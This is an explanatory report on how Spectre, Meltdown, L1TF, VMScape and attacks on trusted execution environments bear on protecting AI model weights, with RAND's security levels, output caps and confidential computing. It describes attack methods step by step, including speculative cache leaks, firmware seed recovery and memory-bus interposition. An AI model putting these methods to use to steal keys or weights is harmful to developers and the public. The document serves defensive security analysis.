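# Spectre and Meltdown as Lessons for Securing AI Model Weights

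## How Spectre and Meltdown leak data across hardware boundaries

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in the design of computer processors. Researchers at Google and several universities and other companies made them public in January 2018. Each flaw lets a program read data that the processor should keep from it, such as another program's passwords, even when the software has no bugs.

People who protect AI models still discuss Spectre and Meltdown because running a model usually requires holding its weights in memory in readable form. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. A developer can keep them encrypted on disk, but ordinary computation needs the plain numbers, so at some point both the weights and their decryption keys are readable in a machine's memory. Hardware isolation protects them from other software on that machine.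 The processor enforces boundaries between programs, and between the virtual machines (VMs, software imitations of a whole computer) that a cloud provider rents to different customers on one physical machine. Some operators add a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator. A TEE is itself a processor feature, so doubts about the processor's isolation extend to it.

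### Discarded work that leaves a trace

Both flaws come from speculative execution, which modern processors use to save time. Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. Instead of waiting, the processor guesses which instructions will be needed, runs them early, and discards the results if the guess is wrong. Before a guess, it saves its registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on. After a wrong guess, it restores them, and the program continues as if nothing had happened. Chip designers therefore assumed that wrong guesses did not affect security, as *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) points out.

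However, the processor does not restore the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data in blocks called lines, typically 64 or 128 bytes each. If a discarded instruction brought a line into the cache, the line stays there, and a program can detect it by timing a read, which is fast if the line is in the cache and slow if it has to come from main memory. This is a side channel, a physical or timing effect of a computation from which an observer can infer secret data.

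An attack puts these pieces together in four steps:

1. The attacker gets the processor to run instructions that it will later discard.
2. Those instructions read a secret.
3. They go on to read a second memory location, and the value of the secret determines which one. The processor copies that line into the cache.
4. The processor discards the work. The attacker times some reads, finds the line that is in the cache, and works back to the secret.

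### Spectre: bounds check bypass

The first variant of Spectre exploits one of the most common precautions in programming, which is to check that a number from outside the program is within range before using it.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, has access to all of the machine's memory. A correctly written kernel routine might keep a list of 16 bytes and a table of 256 entries, one for each possible byte value. When a caller supplies a position, the routine checks that the position is below 16, reads the byte at that position in the list, and then reads the table entry with that byte's number.

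Suppose the list starts at memory address 1,000, and a secret byte with the value 75 sits at address 5,000. The attacker first calls the routine several times with valid positions, so the branch predictor, the part of the processor that records how earlier checks turned out, predicts that the next check will pass. The attacker then pushes the list's length and the whole table out of the cache and calls the routine with position 4,000. The check should fail, but the processor follows the prediction while it waits for the length to arrive from main memory. It reads the secret byte, 4,000 places after the start of the list, and uses its value to read table entry 75. When the length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards the work.

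The attacker times a read of each of the 256 entries. Only the read of entry 75 is fast, because that entry is still in the cache, so the secret byte is 75. The attacker then repeats the process with position 4,001 to get the next byte.

The table's entries must be far enough apart that no two share a cache line, and Kocher and colleagues spaced theirs 256 bytes apart. The attack is more robust than it may look. An attacker without access to the table can fill the cache with other data beforehand and observe which part the processor pushed out. The window is also not especially tight. On one Intel laptop chip, the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions inserted between the check and the read. Kocher and colleagues also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read the memory of the Chrome browser process running it.

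The attack works only if the victim's code contains the right pattern. Horn (2018), writing for Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, had found no exploitable instance in existing software. He supplied the pattern himself using eBPF, a Linux feature that lets ordinary users give the kernel small programs to run. Bounds check bypass was therefore most pressing for systems that run code from untrusted sources, as browsers routinely do.

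### Spectre: branch target injection

The second variant exploits indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program has to look up first. While the processor waits for the destination to arrive from memory, it uses a record of earlier jumps to predict where to go and jumps there. On the chips of 2018, different programs shared that record, and the processor matched entries by only part of an address. One predictor on the Intel chip that Horn reverse-engineered used only the lower 31 bits. An attacker could therefore make jumps in one program until the record pointed to a useful fragment of another program's code, and the processor would then speculatively run that fragment on the victim's data. The fragment must already exist in the victim, but even a simple Windows program loads several megabytes of shared system code, in which Kocher's group found multiple candidates. Horn's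 demonstration matters most for cloud computing because, from inside a VM, it read the kernel memory of the host, the system that runs underneath the VMs. It took 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a machine with 64 GiB of memory and was tailored to one version of the host's kernel.

### Meltdown

Meltdown works regardless of what code the victim runs. In 2018 operating systems kept the kernel's memory in every program's address map, marked as off-limits, to make switching between program and kernel quick. On Linux and OS X the kernel's part of the map covered all of the machine's physical memory, including every other program's data. A program that tried to read the kernel's part of the map got a fault.

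On the vulnerable chips, the fault comes too late to prevent the leak. Horn infers from observed behaviour that checking permission before delivering a value would slow down every read, so the processor passes the value to the following instructions immediately and raises the fault afterwards. Before the fault arrives, the attacker's instructions use the forbidden value to select which cache line to load. The processor then discards the value but leaves the line in the cache.

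In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) first tested the underlying effect with a harmless program. The program raised an error, and a later line, which should never have run, read page 84 of a 256-page array. When they then timed access to every page, only page 84 was fast. With the full attack, they read kernel and physical memory on laptops, desktops and cloud servers. Affected systems included containers, which are customers' isolated programs running on one shared kernel, and VMs under an older mode of the Xen virtualisation software.

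### Which processors

On the evidence available in January 2018, Meltdown affected only Intel processors. Lipp and colleagues found it on Intel designs going back to at least 2010 and left open whether other makers' chips had it too. Horn reproduced it only on an Intel server chip. Spectre affected a much wider range of processors. Kocher and colleagues confirmed it on three generations of Intel processors (Ivy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake), on AMD's Ryzen, and on Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips built to Arm's architecture. Horn's separate tests of bounds check bypass succeeded on Intel, AMD and Arm hardware.

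The list of affected chips has kept growing. In August 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center and KU Leuven showed that commercial RISC-V chips from SiFive and T-Head were vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026). RISC-V is an open processor architecture separate from the Intel and Arm families, which suggests that Spectre is not one company's mistake.

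### Why Meltdown has a fix and Spectre has many

A remedy for Meltdown existed before the flaw was public. Some of its discoverers had earlier designed KAISER, a change to the operating system that removes nearly all kernel memory from the address map while an ordinary program runs. They meant it to hide the kernel's location from attackers, but it also works against Meltdown, because the late permission check does no harm if there is no kernel data at the address to deliver. Windows, Linux and OS X all adopted versions of it. Lipp and colleagues found that it prevents Meltdown "to a large extent", but a little kernel memory remains exposed because it has to stay in the map for programs to call the kernel.

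KAISER does not protect against Spectre. In a Spectre attack, the victim's own code reads memory it is allowed to read, so no permission check fails. The processor acts on a prediction and the action leaves a trace, which is how speculative execution is meant to work. Intel denied in a statement to Project Zero that the processor was "working outside its intended functional specification", and Arm described speculation as leaking information "despite working as intended". These statements are accurate, though they can be read as lawyerly. A single repair is therefore unlikely, because an attacker can look for any mechanism that predicts and any trace that is measurable. In 2018, Kocher and colleagues listed return instructions as a likely next target, and an attack on return prediction is now one of the standard variants.

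Defenders have responded to each variant separately. Programmers rewrite vulnerable code patterns, operating systems clear the branch predictor when control passes between programs that do not trust each other, and newer chips tag predictions so that those from one program do not affect another. Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues, two of whom work at AMD, call the existing defences against branch target injection "often ad-hoc" and too specific to the attacks that prompted them. *SpecIBT* (2026), a paper on formally verified protection, makes the same criticism of software defences, noting that Spectre attacks still sometimes succeed against even the Linux kernel after years of work by many developers.

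Two disclosures from the second half of 2026 bear this out. In August, two MIT researchers got past Intel's and AMD's built-in protections by exploiting the brief interval between when the processor cleans its predictor and when it next relies on it. According to Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, they read the Linux password file in 18 minutes. AMD issued a fix, and Intel paid a bounty. In September, a security group in Amsterdam disclosed Branch Target Reuse, a new form of branch target injection. According to Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, it targets just-in-time compilers, which translate code into machine instructions as a program runs and are used in browsers, language runtimes and the kernel. The attack can extract the scrambled form of a Linux administrator's password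 in minutes, according to Underhill (2026), in *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*.

Slowdowns and expense explain much of the patchwork of fixes. KAISER makes the processor change address maps every time a program calls the kernel, which the old arrangement avoided, so it mainly slows programs that call the kernel often. Clearing the branch predictor discards predictions that would have saved time, but the loss is small if the system does this rarely. For example, a 2025 fix clears the predictor when a VM hands control to part of the host's software, and Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* gives a typical slowdown of about 1%. Thorough fixes can slow systems more, and cloud providers have declined some of them as too expensive.

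### Attacks between virtual machines in 2025 and 2026

L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a relative of Meltdown discovered in January 2018, affects Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation. Normally the processor translates a VM's memory addresses through a second map that the host controls, which keeps the VM inside its own share of memory. If the VM marks an entry in its own map as invalid, a vulnerable processor abandons the translation but still looks up the untranslated address in the L1 cache, the cache nearest the processor core. The VM can then read any of the machine's data that is in that cache at the time.

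Stopping this completely on the older chips means switching off hardware support for the second map. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, describes the performance overhead of doing so as too high for providers, who instead empty the L1 cache before a VM runs and keep mutually untrusted VMs off the same core. The chip still leaks whatever is in the cache, and these precautions only try to keep sensitive data out of it.

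L1TF Reloaded, an attack by Hertogh and colleagues, combines L1TF with a fragment of Spectre that brings secrets into the L1 cache. The attacker asks the hypervisor, the host software that manages VMs, to perform a routine service whose code contains an ordinary range check. A wrong prediction makes the hypervisor load a secret from outside the permitted range into the cache. The hypervisor does nothing further with the secret, so developers had regarded such fragments as harmless and left many in place. But each physical core can run two streams of instructions at once, and the attacker's other stream on the same core uses L1TF to read the secret.

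On Google Cloud, the researchers extracted a web server's private encryption key from another VM in an average of 15 hours, without inside knowledge of the host or the victim. They owned the victim VM and had rented the whole physical machine, with Google's permission, so no customer was at risk. Google confirmed that machines shared among customers use the same hardware and software as the rented one. Its monitoring did not detect the attack. Google paid more than $150,000 for the finding and has since added a deeper defence.

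The same attack on Amazon's cloud obtained only non-sensitive data about the host. Amazon's hypervisor does not keep guests' sensitive data in its own address map, so a mispredicted read exposes nothing of value. This design applies KAISER's principle to the hypervisor, and it worked against a combination of flaws it was not designed to stop. VUSec, which developed the attack, stresses that the deployed fixes for L1TF and Spectre had not addressed the root causes.

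VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich made public in September 2025, needs only Spectre. Processor makers had already stopped a VM from steering predictions in the host's kernel, but they had not fully protected QEMU, a program that runs on the host outside the kernel and imitates devices such as disks for the VM. A malicious VM could mistrain predictions for QEMU and read its memory. On an AMD Zen 4 chip, the researchers found and extracted a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. The attack worked on all five generations of AMD's Zen design and on Intel's Coffee Lake, according to the paper's abstract in Semiconductor Engineering. Linux distributions have patched it, and Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) points to mitigations that its processors already had. The hardware could clear the predictor, but the software did not use that ability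 at the boundary between the VM and QEMU.

The attacks above read memory at tens of bytes to hundreds of kilobytes per second, which is fast enough to steal a cryptographic key, but copying a whole model would take far longer.

In November 2026 Google warned cloud customers about three further flaws, this time in AMD's fifth-generation server chips, code-named Turin. The one new flaw may let an attacker infer data in the L1 cache. Google had already blocked attacks between VMs and from a VM to its host, but customers still had to update their systems to protect programs within a VM from one another. Neither company reported any exploitation. AMD had disclosed the other two flaws in July 2025 for older chips and said the design used in Turin was not vulnerable. It now says the design is affected, though differently from its earlier processors, as The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three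 AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports.

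## The case for separate hardware, and the objection that leaks are too slow

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, makes the case for keeping model weights on separate machines. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and proposed defences. They mention Spectre and Meltdown in a single bullet point in Appendix A, under flaws that are publicly known but that vendors have not fully patched, so a company can install every update and still be exposed. RAND says it is uncertain how much attackers have used the two flaws, since the first weaponised exploit came to light only in 2021. It adds that similar flaws keep turning up, including a new batch in August 2023.

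RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities. OC1 covers amateurs, OC2 professionals making opportunistic attempts, and OC3 criminal syndicates and insiders. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and OC5 the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Five security levels match them, so a system at SL3 should probably stop an OC3 attacker. RAND also scored how feasible each kind of attack is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

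| Kind of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting reported but not fully patched flaws | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get the weights, even if other attacks are also needed. The score also takes into account whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. RAND produced the scores by roughly averaging expert opinion, not by counting incidents.

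Spectre and Meltdown could go in either row. They leak secrets through the cache, and RAND counts caches, especially those shared between cloud customers, among its side channels. The choice matters for criminal groups, which score 3 in one row and 1, meaning probably infeasible, in the other. But the experts were not scoring these two flaws specifically. The top row includes holes in corporate VPN products that attackers exploit within days of a patch, which is much easier than a Spectre attack. The bottom row includes picking up a machine's electrical emissions from outside the room, which requires getting close to the machine, whereas a malicious cloud customer only has to rent a VM. Spectre probably belongs somewhere between the two rows.

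### Separation from SL3 to SL5

Customers of a cloud provider often share a server, which worries RAND's researchers. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, called this "a huge area of potential information leaks" in an interview titled *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). From SL3 upwards, RAND wants the weights, and the encryption keys that protect them, on machines that no other organisation uses and that don't also run less secure programs.

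This rule stops outsiders from mounting the cloud attacks described above. L1TF Reloaded and VMScape both begin with a malicious VM on the victim's host, and an outsider has no VM on a dedicated machine. The rule does not help against an insider or someone who has already got code onto the machine by other means.

At SL4, where the likely attacker is a state agency, RAND stops trusting software assurances and general-purpose hardware at the points where security depends on them. The weights stay in a physically separate setup, which could be one server or a whole data centre. Every connection between it and the outside world passes through a specialised chip that cannot run arbitrary code and accepts only simple requests, such as to run the model. The servers inside still have ordinary processors with the usual flaws, but an outsider would find it much harder to run code on them.

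At SL5, RAND would keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. It proposes protecting those copies with a device that nobody has built, modelled on the tamper-resistant modules that hold the most sensitive encryption keys. The device would run or fine-tune the model but could never output the weights. RAND would also add noise and delays to external connections, so that an observer learns less from their timing. In 2024, RAND said that no one could yet reach SL5.

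The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if its designers believe it would hold if all the others failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, RAND treats the whole system's security as having failed. The layers are meant to withstand attackers who know of flaws that the defender does not, and states may know of many.

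Meltdown shows why this is sensible. It was in Intel chips for years before researchers found it, and anyone who had found it earlier could have read memory that the processor was supposed to isolate. It also shows that a boundary between two programs and a boundary between two VMs should not count as separate layers if both depend on the same processor, because one flaw can break both.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is turning SL5 into a standard with help from engineers at AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), puts model development, training and internal use on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no outside connections. The systems that touch the weights directly sit inside it on smaller isolated networks called Weight Enclaves. Despite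 the name, a Weight Enclave is a group of machines in one facility, not a TEE. Only tested and signed code may run there, which would make it hard for an attacker to even begin a Spectre attack, and hardware limits how much data can leave.

Thiergart and colleagues take their terminology from RAND, but neither Spectre nor Meltdown appears in their reference list. They reach similar measures by similar reasoning, which assumes an attacker whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. Their draft is therefore not evidence that the two processor flaws persuaded anyone to build an air gap.

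### Whether a leak is too slow to matter

RAND reports that many people think leaking a full set of weights through a side channel is infeasible, because weights are very large and side channels are slow. Its experts disagreed most about two topics, one of which was side-channel attacks.

How long a leak would take depends on its speed and on how much data the thief needs. In the original papers, Kocher and colleagues read about 10 KB per second with unoptimised Spectre code, and Lipp and colleagues reached about 500 KB per second with Meltdown. Some frontier models took up a terabyte or more in 2024, but a thief might not need all of that data. Models still work decently when each weight is reduced to 4 bits, and even part of a model might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory, or at most 100 GB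 for a one-terabyte model.

| What the thief reads | Spectre, 10 KB/s | Meltdown, 500 KB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 1 TB | 3.2 years | 23 days |
| Compressed or partial copy, 100 GB | 116 days | 2.3 days |
| Encryption key, 32 bytes, once located | 3 milliseconds | under 0.1 milliseconds |

On these figures, the objection is strong for Spectre but weak for Meltdown, which would take two or three days, and an attacker might well go unnoticed for that long. But Meltdown has had a fix since 2018, and the table overstates the threat from both attacks because they read the memory attached to the main processor. While a model is running, its weights sit mostly in the memory of the accelerators, the chips such as GPUs that do most of the arithmetic. Weights may pass through main memory, for instance when a server loads the model, but an attacker cannot count on finding a terabyte of them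 there to read from start to finish.

RAND replies that a thief can use a side channel to steal a key that decrypts the weights, or a credential that gives access to them, rather than the weights themselves. Keys and credentials are tiny and are often in the main processor's memory.

L1TF Reloaded and VMScape support RAND on this point, since each attack stole an encryption key. They also show that the last row of the table leaves out most of the work, which is finding the key. Reading all of a 64 GiB memory at 10 KB per second would take about 80 days, so an attacker has to work out where to look. Including the search, L1TF Reloaded took hours and VMScape took minutes, and both are fast enough for a practical theft.

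However, a decryption key is useful only to someone who can also get the encrypted weights. If a company keeps a backup in ordinary cloud storage, a thief might download it at full speed and decrypt it elsewhere. RAND lists extra, poorly guarded copies as a separate way of stealing weights. A stolen credential might let the thief skip decryption, although at SL3 RAND requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve any full copy. How much damage a small leak does therefore depends on how well the company controls its copies, which is a separate matter from processor security.

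RAND has since extended its framework to algorithmic secrets, the techniques and know-how behind a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that such secrets are often compact and can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as a conversation or a visible screen. A slow leak rate therefore gives them little protection. At Spectre's rate, an attacker could read a 100 KB file describing a training method in ten seconds.

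Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found that experts' views differed by background. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections, including those against side channels, were necessary or worth the money. Most of those from intelligence work thought them essential for defending against states. It is hard to say who is right. Intelligence veterans may know of attacks that have never become public, but they may also be used to budgets and working conditions that a company would not accept.

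The 2026 report adds little on processors. It repeats the advice not to trust general-purpose hardware at critical points, but at the same level it also recommends using the operating system or hypervisor to keep compartments of secret research apart, for example with VMs. Spectre has repeatedly broken that kind of boundary, so the report's further measures, which include encrypting each compartment separately and sharing as few resources as possible, are necessary.

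### Capping what can leave

RAND's main defence against bulk theft is to limit how much data can leave a machine that holds weights. The reasoning starts from how many people have access, which Nevo said in 2024 was hundreds of employees even at the companies that took security most seriously. If a company gave full access to only 50 people and was 98% sure of each, the chance that at least one would leak the weights would still be almost two in three. With the limit in place, researchers can run whatever code they like on the weights but cannot practically carry them away. In Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo stresses that the limit has to cover every kind of output, because a thief could disguise weights as the results of a calculation.

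RAND's example for SL3 is a server that returns at most 400 KB an hour. That is about 890 bits per second, well above the 100 or so that RAND thinks a researcher can read. Over a year it adds up to about 3.5 GB, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model, so a 100 GB copy would take more than 28 years. At SL4, RAND enforces the cap in hardware, for example with limited-bandwidth cables, and applies it to all network connections combined. It suggests a total of around 5% of the weights' size per year but says the right figure needs more research. At that rate, a thief could take 100 GB from a one-terabyte model in two years, so a cautious defender would set the limit lower.

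Some of RAND's other example limits are much looser. It suggests that each approved researcher could have 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 GB, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. The isolated network at SL5 has a limit of 50 GB a month, so taking 100 GB would also need two months. The protection there comes mainly from the people who must review and approve each transfer.

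Limits on outbound data and separate machines are each less effective without the other. When one cloud customer reads another's memory through a processor flaw, the stolen data leaves over the thief's own connection, so a limit on the victim's output doesn't restrict the theft. If nobody else is on the machine, the data has to leave through the limited connection.

Even then, a cap does not prevent a key from being stolen, because a 32-byte key takes only about 0.3 seconds to send at 400 KB an hour. The cap can still make the key much less valuable if every encrypted copy of the weights is also behind a capped connection. Thiergart and colleagues go further and require accelerators to hold their keys in a secure component that the rest of the machine cannot read. A flaw in the main processor would then not expose the accelerators' keys.

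### What separation costs

Dedicated machines follow most directly from the lessons of Spectre and Meltdown, and are probably the cheapest measure, because cloud providers already rent out whole machines. Further measures cost much more. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet SL4, though a more specialised service might. At a minimum, the company's hardware would need its own room. A company that trains and runs its models on rented cloud capacity would have to reorganise much of its business.

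Output caps also work poorly for a company that serves the public. Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits (12.5 GB) of output a day. If each protected setup could send out only 5% of a one-terabyte model's size per year, it could handle four days of that output, so the company would need about 90 setups. Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they design for a company that uses its best models mainly for its own research. Even so, they suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's reasoning text before its answers leave the Weight Enclave. They have not yet chosen specific limits. They acknowledge that the approach assumes models are much larger than the outputs they send, and that a company would need other controls if this stopped being true.

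Researchers would lose some freedom. Popular software for debugging models and interpretability research gives its users full access to the weights. RAND rules out such access from SL3 upwards unless the work takes place on an isolated computer or network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves altogether, so researchers must test and sign any code before running it on the weights.

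Training across several sites might become impossible, because each Weight Enclave has to be in a single facility with no direct network link to another, and any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft suggests a workaround, which it labels speculative, in which sites exchange training updates once a day by carrying drives between them.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether these measures are worthwhile. Some thought SL3 was sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They argued most about output caps, which some considered very useful and nearly painless, and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Air gaps also leak, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication with the outside happens about 300 times a year on classified networks that are supposed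 to be isolated.

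## The case for confidential computing, and the attacks on it since 2018

Putting weights on separate machines keeps other customers away from them, but an administrator of those machines, or an attacker who takes over an administrator's account, can still read the machines' memory. Confidential computing is meant to remove that access by processing the weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which even the machine's operating system cannot read.

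### How a TEE would protect weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how an AI developer could run a model this way on a cloud provider's servers. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, since renamed Irregular. In their design, the developer encrypts the weights and may leave the encrypted copy in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key management system holds the decryption key. To get that key, a server goes through four steps:

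1. The server starts a small loader program inside a TEE, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program.
2. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation containing the fingerprint and the public key.
3. The key management system checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it encrypts the weights' decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the TEE has the private key, so the rest of the server cannot read the message as it passes through.
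4. The TEE decrypts the weights in its protected memory and runs the model. Prompts come in and responses go out through one predefined channel.

The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the rest of the server. Attestation proves which program is running, but a loader with a bug that leaks the weights would still pass the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the developer and the cloud provider to be able to read the loader's source code and confirm that the running program matches it.

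The key management system is another weak point. If it is the cloud provider's standard service, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the access rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE.

### What supporters claim for it

RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 wherever it is available, on three conditions. The TEE must protect against physical attacks, generate and store the key that encrypts the weights, and run only audited and signed code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the second condition effectively puts the key management system inside the TEE, which is harder than using a cloud provider's service.

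RAND makes this recommendation without mentioning Spectre or Meltdown. Li (2025), in *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, does link variants of the two flaws to Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the main technologies for turning a whole VM into a TEE. Vendors have patched the known variants, but Li accepts that undiscovered ones may exist.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic class side channels and forged attestations as "systemic risks", meaning that they come with the hardware. A developer can do little about either except install patches promptly and, at SL5, employ experts to look for zero-days. Their paper covers running a finished model but not training one. It also leaves out the connections between accelerators, although the largest models run on many accelerators at once. They also warn that an insecure backup of the weights could defeat the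 whole system.

Irregular claims only that confidential computing is one part of a security system for model weights. Its support is not independent of RAND's, because Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report.

The slowdown from confidential computing used to be a common objection, but it is becoming less important. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, with changes to software and configuration, a protected model runs almost as fast as an unprotected one.

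### Attacks on TEEs

Critics often group the attacks on TEEs together, but only some of them use speculative execution, and they require very different kinds of access.

| Attack | Target | Speculative execution? | Access needed | What the attacker gets | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Intel SGX | Yes | Code running on the machine | TEE memory, including attestation keys | Processor updates and new keys |
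| TDX module flaws (2026) | Intel TDX | Yes | A protected VM on the machine | Potentially, memory of the software that manages the TEEs | Security advisories |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan chips | No | Full software control of the host | The seed of the chip's attestation keys | MilanLaunchy mitigated in 2021, no action on BadFuse |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | No | Physical access and control of the operating system | Attestation keys (Intel), a signing key inside a VM (AMD) | Out of scope |

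Foreshadow was the original form of L1TF, the relative of Meltdown that reads data from the L1 cache. It targeted SGX, an Intel technology that protects part of a single program. SGX encrypts data in main memory, but the data is unencrypted in the cache, where Foreshadow read it. According to a timeline of TEE attacks on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Foreshadow could read arbitrary SGX memory. Intel updated its processors to clear the cache when they leave a TEE, and replaced the attestation keys.

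Intel designed TDX after Spectre became public, but TDX still had speculative-execution flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes one in the TDX module, the Intel software that manages the protected VMs. The module handles a VM's requests to read or write certain processor registers, and a malicious VM can use those requests to carry out what is essentially bounds check bypass, the first Spectre variant, against the module. Repeating the attack could leak the module's memory one bit at a time.

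#### A root seed taken by software

The attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server chips, published in May 2026, does not exploit speculative execution. On these chips, a small separate processor signs the attestations. It derives its signing key by repeatedly applying a one-way function to a secret root seed stored in the chip's fuses. Older firmware gets a key produced by more applications of the function, and cannot compute a newer version's key from it. An attacker who breaks old firmware should therefore be unable to pass it off as the current version.

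*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes two attacks that get around this. The first, MilanLaunchy, takes over the small processor by loading old firmware. Milan chips check AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware, so an attacker can change the decryption key, and therefore the code that runs, without invalidating the signature. The attacker tries about four billion keys, which takes a few minutes on average, to find one that turns the firmware's first instruction into a jump to the attacker's code.

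The other attack, BadFuse, recovers the seed. The chip stops software from reading the seed's fuses after start-up but not from writing to them, and a write can only change a 0 to a 1. The attacker writes a 1 to one bit, restarts the machine and checks whether the derived key has changed. If it has, the bit was 0. After doing this for all 256 bits, the attacker has the original seed and can sign attestations for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released. All of this works remotely for someone with full control of the host, such as a dishonest cloud operator, but not for an ordinary customer.

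AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021. AMD told Shen and Qin that it saw no need to act on BadFuse, because an attacker has to carry out MilanLaunchy first. This reply is unconvincing because the flaw is in start-up code that AMD cannot change, so an attacker who controls the host can reinstall the old firmware. The key chain was supposed to make that harmless, but BadFuse defeats the key chain. AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy. For now, a cautious developer could refuse to send weights to Milan machines.

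#### A physical attack for under $1,000

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a small circuit board between a server's memory and its slot, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. When an Intel TEE signs an attestation, it reads entries from a table, and the secret key determines which ones. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every entry, saw which ones the TEE read, and worked out the key from a single signature. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

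The Intel machine was fully up to date. Chuang and colleagues could use its key to sign false attestations on any computer. They also ran an AI chat program with no TEE protection and still passed the attestation check for NVIDIA's confidential computing by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different machine.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no mitigations. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

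An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. Intel dropped this on servers to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Large models need that much memory, so encryption that resists the attack would have to cover far more memory than it did before.

#### Attacks by a malicious host

Some attacks don't require physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which misdirects memory traffic while an AMD server starts up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, a malicious host can then use software alone to read and write a protected VM's memory and forge its attestations, with a 100% success rate.

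*TDXRay* (2026) describes a weaker attack, in which a malicious host infers data from a TDX VM by observing how the VM uses memory and the cache. The researchers warned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies in November 2025. Intel replied in a document also titled *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak if programmers follow Intel's guidance.

Most of these attacks took keys, but Unmitigated Risk's timeline also lists HyperTheft (2024), which extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. AMD has since added a feature that hides the ciphertext from the host's software, but someone with a device on the memory bus can still read it. Chuang and colleagues used such a device to take a signing key from a VM on AMD's newer Zen 5 chips.

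### Why losing an attestation key is worse than a leak

A side channel exposes only the data on one machine, and only as fast as it leaks. An attacker with an attestation key, by contrast, can set up an ordinary, unprotected computer and sign a statement that it is a genuine TEE running the approved loader. The key management system accepts the signature and sends the decryption key. If the attacker also has the encrypted weights, which the design allows to be kept in less secure storage, they can decrypt the whole model at once.

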